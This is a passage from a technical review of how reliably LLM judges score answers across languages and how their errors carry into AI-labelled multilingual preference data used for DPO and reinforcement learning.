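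Fu and Liu also compared each language with English. On the passage questions, verdicts in Spanish and German had kappas of 0.30 to 0.61 with the English ones. On the maths problems, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, so their agreement was barely better than chance. Fu and Liu conclude that consistency is particularly poor in low-resource languages. They give no cut-off for "low-resource" and apply the term to Arabic as well as Telugu.

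Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Fu and Liu tested versions of Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters and found no steady trend. On translation, the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. The largest Aya did better than the smaller ones, but only slightly on translation. Aya's multilingual training brought no clear benefit either, since its average kappa of 0.27 was the same as Qwen's, but this is weak evidence because the two models also differ in size and much else. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised kappa slightly on the passage questions, from 0.25 to 0.32, while a more detailed rubric didn't help.

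### What a low kappa means when every answer is correct

Fu and Liu used only the dataset's reference answers in the study because incorrect answers that match across languages are hard to obtain. A good judge should therefore accept nearly every answer, and kappa is hardest to interpret when nearly all verdicts are the same.

The published figures are enough to recover the raw agreement between languages. If a judge accepts a share *a* of the answers over all languages, two verdicts match by chance with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 1 − 2a(1 − a). Putting this into the formula for kappa and solving for the observed agreement gives

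agreement = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − kappa)

Aya accepted 96.86% of the XQuAD answers and had a kappa of 0.30. For a randomly chosen answer and pair of languages, it therefore gave the same verdict in both languages about 96% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.9686 × 0.0314 × 0.70).

If a judge rejects an answer in one language, the chance that it rejects the same answer in another is (1 − a) + a × kappa. The table applies both formulas to XQuAD.

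| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between two languages | Rejected in one language, also rejected in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% | 16% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 0.36 | 92% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% | 27% |

GPT-4o is the most consistent judge by kappa, and GPT-3.5 is among the least consistent. But GPT-4o gave different verdicts in two languages more than twice as often as GPT-3.5 did. Four of the five judges had a low kappa on XQuAD even though their verdicts rarely changed between languages.

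Kappa still measures whether a judge rejects the same answers in each language. Llama 3.3 rejected 21% of the answers overall and only 27% of those it had rejected in another language, so its rejections had little to do with the answers themselves. Aya rejected 3% of answers overall but 32% of those it had rejected in another language. Some of these answers may have been questionable.

The inconsistency was serious in some cases. On the maths problems, agreement between two languages ranged from 59% for Llama 3.3 to 80% for GPT-4o, and Aya accepted only 56% of the correct solutions. The summary results are harder to interpret because a reference summary can be poor. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the reference summaries with a kappa of 0.54, the highest in the study. If it rejected the same weak summaries in every language, those rejections were correct.

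A worse problem is that the test contains no wrong answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have perfect accuracy and would never change its verdict between languages. Fu and Liu acknowledge that the lack of incorrect answers limits how far their results apply in practice. Their test could not have caught an error like Prometheus 2 giving a top score to an incoherent reading test in Amharic.

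### Right and wrong answers in equal number

Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict across languages with 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. They paired each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, using the same wrong option in every language. They gave the judge the question, all four options and one proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was correct.

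Two of the three judges tested, GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8-27B, are general-purpose language models, and both returned a verdict without an explanation. The third, Jev from TypeSafe AI, is a decision model, which outputs a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Jev cost between 1/61 and 1/31 as much to run as GPT-6.1, which makes it attractive for large labelling jobs.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa, 23 languages |
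|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

These kappas are far above those of 2025, but most of the difference could come from the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 98% of wrong ones in every language, and makes its mistakes at random. Its verdicts in any two languages then match on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96%, of the answers. When half the answers are wrong, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.92. When all the answers are right, chance agreement is also 96% and kappa is 0. The same judge would therefore get a much higher kappa in the 2026 study than in the 2025 one.

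When a test set contains only correct answers, kappa measures whether a judge repeats its mistakes from one language to the next, but when the set is balanced between correct and incorrect answers, it mainly measures whether the judge can tell them apart in every language. The studies also used different tasks, languages and judges, so the difference between their kappas doesn't measure how much judges have improved.

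Averages over 23 languages hide large differences between individual languages. The next table gives the share of correct verdicts in eight languages, along with each language's resource group in the dataset.

| Language | Group | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 97.3% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Hindi | High | 96.1% | 88.6% | 77.8% |
| Bengali | Mid | 95.7% | 88.7% | 77.3% |
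| Albanian | Low | 96.6% | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Welsh | Low | 96.8% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Burmese | Low | 94.9% | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| Odia | Low | 95.7% | 81.4% | 72.7% |
| Yoruba | Low | 93.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |

GPT-6.1 lost about four points between English and Yoruba, while Jev lost 19 and Qwen 21. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 77.5% of the time in Yoruba and 96.8% of the time in Albanian. Whether a language is low-resource doesn't by itself determine how well a judge does, since Jev and Qwen both did better in Albanian than in Hindi.

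Jev and Qwen also made opposite kinds of mistakes. In the low-resource group, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were correct in English but wrong in the other language, and only 1.4% were wrong in English but correct in the other language. Most of the new mistakes were wrong answers that Jev rejected in English but accepted in the other language. These made up 8.25% of all answers. Half of all answers were wrong, so Jev newly accepted about one wrong answer in six, compared with about one in 50 for GPT-6.1. Qwen's new mistakes were mainly right answers that it rejected, in all three resource groups. On one question, all the judges were correct in English, but in Welsh Jev accepted the wrong option and Qwen rejected the right one.

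Applied to these judges, Fu and Liu's design would have caught most of Qwen's new mistakes but missed nearly four-fifths of Jev's in low-resource languages. Jev would have looked like the safer judge, though its errors are worse for many uses because a developer who filters answers with it keeps false statements, while filtering with Qwen throws away good Yoruba text.

Jev's leniency resembles the language offset that Zhou and colleagues found, but an offset explains only part of the problem. Jev was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in Yoruba than in English. The chance that it gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 97.8% in English to 86.6% in Yoruba. Jev separated right from wrong answers about as well in Tajik (96.0%) as in Japanese (96.1%), but gave fewer correct verdicts in Tajik (87.1% against 89.9%),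 so some of the Tajik errors probably come from a threshold that is too low for that language.

### Knowing the answer and agreeing with people

On exam questions, a judge that is accurate in every language will almost always give the same verdict in each. GPT-6.1 misjudged 2.7% of the answers in English and 6.9% in Yoruba. Its two verdicts on an answer can differ only if one of them is wrong, so they matched on at least 90.4% of the answers.

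Most of what developers ask judges to assess has no answer key. Liu and colleagues also tested the three judges against several sets of human labels, including MENLO's native-speaker ratings in 47 language varieties and the labels for METAL's summaries. They also used MEMERAG, which contains sentences that a model wrote from retrieved passages in five languages. The judge has to decide whether the passages support each sentence.

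| Judge | Kappa across languages, exam answers | Correlation with ratings, MENLO | Better answer chosen, MENLO | Correlation with ratings, METAL | Correct verdicts, MEMERAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 72.0% | 0.63 | 73.5% |
| Jev | 0.81 | 0.29 | 74.6% | 0.60 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 0.31 | 74.7% | 0.65 | 74.1% |

(The MEMERAG figures average the judge's accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences.)

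Qwen, the least consistent judge on the exam questions, came first in all four comparisons with human labels. Most of its leads are too small to matter, but GPT-6.1's large advantage in consistency clearly didn't carry over to agreement with people. Liu and colleagues couldn't measure consistency on MENLO because its prompts differ from one language to the next, so GPT-6.1 may or may not rate these answers consistently across languages. Still, the table shows that near-perfect consistency on exam questions is little indication of how well a judge's ratings match those of native speakers.

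Noise in the human ratings probably explains little of why GPT-6.1's correlation with them is only 0.30. MENLO's raters agreed with one another at 0.84. If that figure is the reliability of their ratings, a perfect judge could still reach a correlation of √0.84, or about 0.92, and correcting GPT-6.1's correlation for noise raises it only to 0.30 / 0.92, or 0.33. The reliability would have to be 0.09 for a perfect judge to reach no more than 0.30.

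The 0.84 may be somewhat inflated, since the experts' feedback could have given the raters shared habits that an outside judge has no access to. Even so, two other results suggest that the ratings contain a good deal of signal that a judge could detect. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout on part of the ratings, its F1 on unseen prompts rose from 36% to 46%, which would not happen if the ratings were random noise. GPT-6.1 also did better on the same ratings when it saw two answers together. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to ordering roughly 60% of random pairs correctly, if both sets of scores are normally distributed, but in the direct comparisons GPT-6.1 chose the answer that people had rated higher 72% of the time.

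The low correlation also isn't explained by raters in some languages being stricter than raters in others. Within single varieties, GPT-6.1's correlation averages about 0.29, almost the same as for all varieties together. It ranges from 0.49 in Korean to 0.16 in Swahili and 0.09 in Italian, even though Italian has plenty of training data.

A better explanation is that the answers were close in quality, since they all came from strong models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. METAL's summaries included deliberately bad ones, and GPT-6.1's correlation there was twice as high. GPT-6.1 also gave its MENLO ratings as just a digit, with little reasoning. But the native speakers who rated the answers agreed with one another at 0.84, so they evidently saw differences that the judge missed.

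### Rankings of models in three related languages

Developers often use a judge to rank models, and a ranking can stay the same across languages even if the scores don't. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) tested whether rankings stay the same in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, three related languages with rich systems of word endings. They had six models write customer-support conversations in each language from the same settings, such as the industry, the customer's problem and the number of messages. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 conversations from each model in each language, and they used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed across languages.

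The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable, with taus between 0.70 and 0.99 for the three pairs of languages, even though the scores themselves differed a lot between languages. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, averaged 1.63 out of 4 for grammar in Estonian and about 2.3 in the other two languages. Either Mixtral's grammar is worse in Estonian or GPT-5-mini scores Estonian more strictly, and we would need ratings from native speakers of all three languages to tell which.

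Chung and Freienthal's main claim is that the rankings for coherence broke down, with taus close to zero or below it. Their own averages don't bear this out:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
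| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The order is nearly the same in all three languages. The top two models, whose averages differ by 0.01 or 0.02, swap places, as do the bottom two, whose averages differ by 0.02 to 0.22. Tau computed from these averages is at least 0.8 for every pair of languages, about as high as for grammar. The published tau for Finnish and Hungarian also differs between the main text (−0.17) and the appendix (0.28).

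Even a real change in the rankings might not come from the judge. The models wrote new conversations in each language, so one of them could be more coherent in Finnish than in Estonian. Chung and Freienthal argue that the content was comparable because a similarity measure stayed between 0.89 and 0.94 everywhere, but that measure compares a model's conversations with one another and doesn't test whether they make sense. Native speakers rated conversations only in Estonian.

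The judge also had to guess the settings behind each conversation, and the rankings on this task did change a lot between languages. But when Chung and Freienthal tried six judges on the Finnish conversations, all six did about as well as chance on the settings with two options, such as whether the agent was junior or senior. The rankings were therefore based partly on guesses, which would make them shift in any language.

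The study's finding that the language of the instructions matters little does hold up. Translating the instructions into Estonian changed GPT-5-mini's averages by at most 0.11 points. Liu and colleagues found the same for Jev in 22 languages, where 89.4% of its verdicts were correct with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones.

### Different judges, different verdicts

A judge can be consistent across languages and still disagree with every other judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe and whether it contained enough warnings. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses in English, and Google Translate translated them into five other languages. One set of 300 responses dealt with advice and decisions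 in areas such as finance and hiring, and another set of 56 dealt with violence and other obvious harms.

For the obvious harms, the judges agreed almost perfectly in every language on whether a response was a refusal, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.89 or higher. They agreed less on whether it was safe, with alpha at 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Raw agreement stayed between 90% and 92%, so the lower alphas partly reflect how few responses the judges called unsafe.

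The judges had no common standard for the safety of advice, and their agreement was no better than chance in English, Arabic, Hindi and Telugu (alpha between −0.04 and −0.01). Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the English responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict to every one of its own responses in all six languages, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but didn't show which responses were safe.

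When judges rated the safety of advice, the choice of judge affected the verdict more than the language did. A single judge gave the same verdict in two languages 80% to 100% of the time, while two judges reading the same English response agreed only 74% of the time. Translation could still change a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi version of one response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though it had no warnings either.

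## What the errors do to AI-labelled preference data

A preference record shows which answer the judge preferred but usually leaves out the scores. A scoring error therefore disappears when a developer turns the judge's verdicts into training data, unless it changed which answer the judge preferred. In that case the label is wrong, and the new model learns from it.

### Where a language offset cancels

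A common way to train on preference records is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the same model. For each record, it computes how much more likely the model has become to write the chosen answer, relative to the copy, and subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer:

margin = β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

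Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the copy gives it, and β is a constant. Training increases σ(margin), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge's scores don't appear in these formulas, so an offset that raises the scores of both answers in a pair equally has no effect on training.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, built a training method on this argument. They hypothesised that an evaluator only has to rank answers consistently within each language, even if its scores aren't comparable between languages. They scored 64 answers to each prompt, chose the highest-scoring one and rejected the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are continuous, adding a constant to all 64 or pulling them all toward a midpoint in the same proportion changes neither pick, because the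 mean and standard deviation change with them.

### Where the offset remains

Some developers train on every answer that scores above a fixed threshold instead of forming pairs. An offset then affects which answers are included. Skywork-LLaMA, which was far more lenient in Ukrainian than in English, would let poorer answers into the Ukrainian training set. Keeping the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, with no threshold, avoids this.

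In reinforcement learning, the scores themselves serve as rewards. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising drift from the original model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, give the standard formula for the model that does best under this objective:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(score / β) / W

W is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1. If every answer to a prompt gets the same bonus b, W grows by the same factor as the numerator, and the bonus cancels. But a judge may give the bonus only to answers in Hindi, and a model can reply to an English prompt in Hindi. The bonus then multiplies the odds of a Hindi answer over an equally good English one by e^(b/β). With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148, so a model that mistakenly replied in Hindi once in 10,000 times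 would do so about once in 70. A separate check on the language of the reply would prevent this.

A bonus that cancels in the formula can still disturb training. If the training algorithm subtracts one average reward for all languages, a mediocre Hindi answer looks better than average and a mediocre English one looks worse. Algorithms that compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt avoid this problem.

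Pairs that mix languages are also exposed to these errors. The multilingual version of *CroCo* appears to include such pairs, because the researchers tested whether the prompt should be in the language of the chosen or rejected answer. They also checked whether the method simply chose English answers and rejected the rest, and found that it chose answers in all the languages. This rules out a total preference for English, but a bonus for some languages could still have decided many of the pairs.

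Finally, an offset stops cancelling at the top of the scale. Suppose native speakers would give 10% of answers a 1, 10% a 2, 20% a 3, 30% a 4 and 30% a 5. Two answers picked at random would tie 24% of the time, leaving 76 usable pairs in 100. If a judge adds a point to every score, up to a maximum of 5, 42% of pairs tie and only 58 in 100 are usable. All 18 lost pairs compare a 4 with a 5, so the remaining data don't show what separates a good answer from an excellent one. If the developer breaks ties at random, about nine of the 18 get the wrong label. This problem occurred in Odia, where GPT-4 gave the top models tied scores.

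### What wrong labels cost

A judge with weak discrimination produces wrong labels. Suppose that it picks the answer native speakers would choose with probability p and that its mistakes are random. Suppose also that when only one of two answers uses a polite form of address, native speakers prefer that answer 60% of the time. The share of the judge's labels that favour politeness is then

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

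This is 58% in English, where the judge has p = 0.9, and 54% in another language, where the same judge has p = 0.7. The native speakers' lead of 10 points over an even split shrinks to 8 points in English and 4 in the other language. In general, random mistakes multiply the lead by 2p − 1, which is 0.8 and 0.4 in these two cases.

The random error in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so a developer needs about four times as many pairs to detect a lead half as large ((0.8 / 0.4)² = 4). The table compares judges of different accuracy against perfect labels.

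| Judge picks the native speakers' choice | Signal (2p − 1) | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

These ratios are a rule of thumb, because training a language model is more complicated than estimating a single proportion. But 70% is a realistic accuracy even for a recent judge, since GPT-6.1 reached 72% on the pairs in *MENLO*.

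Training on more pairs makes up for the precision lost to the judge's errors, but it doesn't restore the size of the score differences that the reward model learns. If native speakers would always choose the same answer from a pair, a reward model trained on the judge's labels learns a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. The difference is 2.2 at 90% accuracy and 0.85 at 70%. A chatbot trained on these rewards, with the same penalty for drift in both languages, will therefore change less in the language where the judge is less accurate.

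This calculation may overstate the damage. Judges make most of their mistakes on pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality, and mislabelling such a pair does less harm than ranking a useless answer above a good one.

### Random and systematic errors

The calculation holds only for random mistakes. Suppose that 70 of 100 pairs differ in accuracy and 30 in how natural the language sounds. A judge that gets all 70 right and all 30 wrong has the same 70% accuracy as before, but training on ten times as many pairs would only reinforce the model's bias against natural-sounding language. Both judges have the same overall accuracy, so a developer would need to measure accuracy separately for each kind of pair to tell them apart.

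Real LLM judges make systematic mistakes. *PARIKSHA* found that they agreed with native speakers less on cultural questions than on others, so their wrong labels would cluster there. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, where LLM judges that compared answers in pairs ranked the models in the opposite order to native speakers. Training on such labels would push a model toward the kind of Bashkir that native speakers like least.

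The same judges did better when they scored each answer directly, but they still misjudged the correctness of the language. Native speakers gave YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B an average of 3.82 for correctness and GPT-2 base, a much smaller and older model, 2.33. The judges gave them 2.56 and 2.66. The judges' correctness scores correlated only weakly with the native speakers' (0.16), and the correlation was not statistically significant. On grammar, the judges put YandexGPT ahead of GPT-2 medium, as the native speakers did, but by 0.76 points instead of 1.78.

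GPT-4 and the judges in *MENLO* agreed more closely with native speakers when they saw two answers at once, but the Bashkir judges did worse. One language isn't enough to overturn the earlier finding, but it shows that a developer can't assume pairwise labels are safer in a language where nobody has tested them.

### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

If a developer can afford some human labels, simply adding them to the AI labels doesn't remove a systematic error, because the AI labels still outnumber them. Xia and colleagues use the human labels to estimate the error instead. People label a small set of pairs, and the judge labels the same set. The method, debiased DPO, then trains on

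corrected loss = loss on all AI-labelled pairs − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The average over the small set measures how far the judge's labels distort the loss, and subtracting it removes the distortion, at least on average. If the answers in the small set came from a different model, the method gives more weight to those the current model would be likely to write. The method can correct systematic errors as well as random ones, provided the small set contains enough examples of them. A set without cultural questions, for example, provides no information about the judge's mistakes on them.

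Xia and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. With N AI-labelled pairs, n human-labelled pairs and a disagreement rate ν between the judge and people, the limit grows with

√(1 / N) + √(ν / n)

plus a third term for errors in the weights. The second part stays the same if n rises in proportion to ν. By this formula, a language where the judge disagrees with people on 30% of pairs needs three times as many human labels as one where it disagrees on 10%. The languages with the fewest available raters may therefore need the most human labels.

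Their tests mostly used random errors. They took English datasets, flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. In another test, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the weak labels, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, supplied labels in place of human ones. The two sets of labels matched on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates against fixed comparison answers or, for the film reviews, against the starting model.

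| Task | Source of wrong labels | Ordinary DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO with all correct labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | Weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

(For summaries and dialogue, the figures come from the less random of two settings for generating text.)

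The correction helped in every case, but in dialogue it closed much less of the gap when the wrong labels came from a model. One likely reason is that a model's mistakes follow a pattern, which a small sample captures less completely than it captures random flips. The last test used Qwen3-30B both to supply the "correct" labels and to score the results. The method has not been tested with native speakers' labels in a low-resource language.

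Xia and colleagues propose a second method that estimates preference probabilities directly and so doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Its error depends on the product of the error in the judge's preferences and the error in the estimate of how the answers were generated, so if either is small, the other has less effect.

### How developers build multilingual pairs

The four methods in the table for building multilingual preference data differ in what they translate and what they use to label the pairs, but all start from English prompts.

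| Method | Prompts | Answers | Source of the labels | Training languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) | About 50,000, machine-translated | One translated from English, one written directly | Cohere's reward model | 23 |
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding (2025) | 3,000, machine-translated | 10 per prompt from the model in training | The model's own probabilities | English, French, German, Russian, Spanish |
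| *CM-Align* (2025) | 1,500 to 4,500 per task, translated by GPT-4o | 30 per prompt from the model in training | Similarity to an English answer | English, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish |
| *CroCo* (2026) | 20,000, machine-translated | 64 per prompt, usually from the model in training | A reward model trained on English preferences | Seven larger European languages, plus Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh |

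*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Cohere and its research group built AI-labelled preference data. They translated prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, into 22 languages. One Cohere model, Command, answered in English, and they translated its answers. Another, Command R+, answered directly in each language. Cohere's reward model then compared the two answers, and the translated one lost 91% of the time.

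The pairs would therefore be largely the same if a simple rule had rejected every translated answer. As a result, the labels depend less on the reward model's skill in each language, and training on them teaches the new model to avoid text that sounds translated. But the two answers also came from models of different ability, so the labels may partly reward Command R+'s general style. They contain little information about which of two natural-sounding answers a native speaker would prefer.

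Implicit cross-lingual rewarding, which Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, introduced, needs no separate reward model. It starts with a model that has already gone through DPO in English. That training made the model more likely to write the kind of answer people prefer in English, so a comparison with the model from before the training gives a score:

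score = β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) − α × length

The last term penalises long answers. To score a Spanish answer, the method shows the model the English prompt with an added instruction to reply in Spanish. It then pairs the highest-scoring answer, labelled as chosen, with the lowest-scoring one, labelled as rejected. The model trained on these pairs writes new answers, and the process repeats.

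Yang and colleagues compared the labels on 100 pairs per language with GPT-4o's choices. The two agreed on 71% of pairs in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. With prompts in the answer's own language, agreement fell to between 54% and 57% outside English. Translating the answers into English before scoring them lowered it further, to between 46% and 48%, about the same as guessing. With 100 pairs, each figure could easily be off by several points, and the reference choices came from GPT-4o rather than native speakers. If the 61% for Spanish is accurate, it gives a signal of 0.22, so a developer would need about 20 times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

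In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach because a model trained mainly on English may give unreliable scores in other languages. Their method generates 30 English answers and keeps the one most similar to the rest as a reference. In each other language, the answer closest to this reference becomes the chosen one and the most distant answer becomes the rejected one. For mathematics, "closest" means having the same final result. For code, the method compares the programs, and for general questions it compares numerical representations of the answers' meaning.

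### Measured gains and transfer from English

Training on such labels can bring measurable gains. With *CM-Align*, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 51.2% to 58.4% in Swahili and from 44.0% to 51.6% in Bengali, although neither was a training language. These scores count correct answers, so no judge could have inflated them. But the version of the method that produced them also used the known solutions to the training problems. The result therefore shows that preference training can transfer between languages, though it is much weaker evidence of how well an AI label matches a native speaker's choice.

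Dang and colleagues found transfer between languages in open-ended answers too, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. After reinforcement learning on English pairs alone, their model won 46.3% and lost 39.3% of comparisons with the original model in the other 22 languages. When the same number of pairs covered five languages, it won 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the 18 languages without training data.

The gains in *CroCo* are smaller on tests with fixed answers. For EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, score changes ranged from −1.3 to +3.6 points, and 10 of the 14 were gains. For the smaller Tiny Aya 3B, changes ranged from −0.5 to +0.6 points. *CroCo* reports 11 gains for Tiny Aya, but its table shows seven gains and seven losses. The stronger result is that DPO did little harm, while ordinary fine-tuning on translated answers lowered scores by up to 11.3 points. A wrong label on a pair of the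 model's own answers shifts the model less in the wrong direction than training it to copy a badly translated text.

Safety may be the easiest preference to carry over from English, since native speakers of most languages probably also want a chatbot to refuse to help with serious crimes. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) translated 100 English pairs of safe and unsafe answers into six languages and measured the gap between the average log-probability per token that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the safe answers and to the unsafe ones. The gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. The paper's method trains the model to bring the gap in each language closer to the English one.

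On one set of harmful prompts, the share of successful attacks in Swahili fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, while ordinary DPO on the same pairs left it at 37.1%. (DPO did help in Swahili on another set.) Since both methods used the same 700 pairs, the quality of the labels can't explain the difference. The small initial gaps suggest that a model's own probabilities would be a poor source of labels in Bengali or Swahili, even when one answer is clearly unsafe.

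The strongest practical argument for AI labels is that native-speaker labels are scarce. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a website where the French government collects people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The project plans to add European languages with little evaluation data and aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each. A language without a government or company willing to pay for such a project is unlikely to get that much data, and without AI labels it may have no preference data at all.

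Preference data from any source also has limits in such languages. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which trained models to tutor people in low-resource languages, DPO alone often did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers argue that this happens because a model that can barely write the language produces few good answers to prefer, which better labels would not fix.

### English as the standard

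A model trained on labels that come from English can't learn from them a preference that English speakers don't have. This problem is clearest in *CM-Align*, which rejects the answer that differs most from the English one. Suppose a user asks in Bengali how to turn down an invitation from an older relative. An answer that follows Bengali manners may differ from the English reference because it is better, and the method would then label it as the worse one. The design makes much more sense for mathematics, where the right answer is the same everywhere.

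The other methods allow for more variation, but English still shapes their labels. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding scores every answer under an English prompt, using preferences learned in English, and *CroCo* uses a reward model trained on English preferences. Translated prompts add to the problem because English speakers wrote the original questions. The data may contain few questions like the ones about local culture that native speakers wrote for *PARIKSHA*.

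A model aligned to one group's preferences may also become worse at recognising another's. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, examined the internal activations of language models as they read chosen and rejected answers. They used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, and grouped its conversations by the users' location and age. The average activations for chosen and rejected answers differed clearly before alignment, but much less or not at all afterwards. On standard preference datasets, alignment instead increased the difference. This suggests that aligned models may be poor judges for groups outside the mainstream, though a smaller difference in activations doesn't prove that a model's verdicts would be wrong.

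Their alternative is to collect up to 500 human labels, train a simple classifier on the model's activations and use it to label 50,000 more pairs. The main training experiments used standard English datasets, so the method remains a promising idea for low-resource languages.

### Gains scored by other models

Most of the reported gains in open-ended writing are measured by LLM judges. If the judge that scores a model shares the faults of the evaluator that labelled its training data, the model scores higher for learning those faults. Suppose both prefer fluent answers with an imported, formal tone that native speakers dislike. Training makes the model more formal, so its win rate rises while native speakers like its answers less.

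Dang and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by labelling with Cohere's reward model and scoring with GPT-4-Turbo, but using two different models is only a partial safeguard. The two agreed on 87.3% of rankings, averaged over the 23 languages. This high agreement may mean that both match native speakers or only that they share the same preferences, and the study had no native speakers to tell which.

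*CroCo* reports results from two judges, which makes the problem easier to see. The reward model that labelled the pairs was built on Qwen3-8B. One judge, Qwen3.6-35B, is from the same family, and the other, Magistral Small, is from the French company Mistral. The table shows how often the trained Tiny Aya 3B beat its original version, corrected for length.

| Language | Qwen3.6 as judge | Magistral as judge |
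|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 66.3% | 53.7% |
| German | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Spanish | 61.3% | 54.9% |
| Danish | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| Italian | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| French | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| English | 55.5% | 47.4% |

With Magistral as the judge instead of Qwen3.6, the average lead over an even split falls from 11.0 points to 1.8 for Tiny Aya, but only from 6.2 to 4.2 for EuroLLM-9B. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suggest that Magistral is simply a weaker judge, since it picked the better answer in 78.9% of pairs on M-RewardBench, compared with 90.8% for Qwen3.6. By the label-noise calculation, which is a rough check, random mistakes at those accuracy rates would make Magistral's leads about 0.71 times as large as Qwen3.6's (0.578 / 0.816), or 4.4 points for EuroLLM-9B and 7.8 for Tiny Aya.

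Random mistakes therefore explain the EuroLLM result well but leave most of the drop for Tiny Aya unexplained. One possibility is that Qwen3.6 shares preferences with the Qwen-based reward model, and that Tiny Aya learned to satisfy them. Another is that Magistral judges Tiny Aya's answers less accurately than those on M-RewardBench. *CroCo* includes no human evaluation and doesn't measure how well the reward model ranks answers in each language, though its central argument depends on this.

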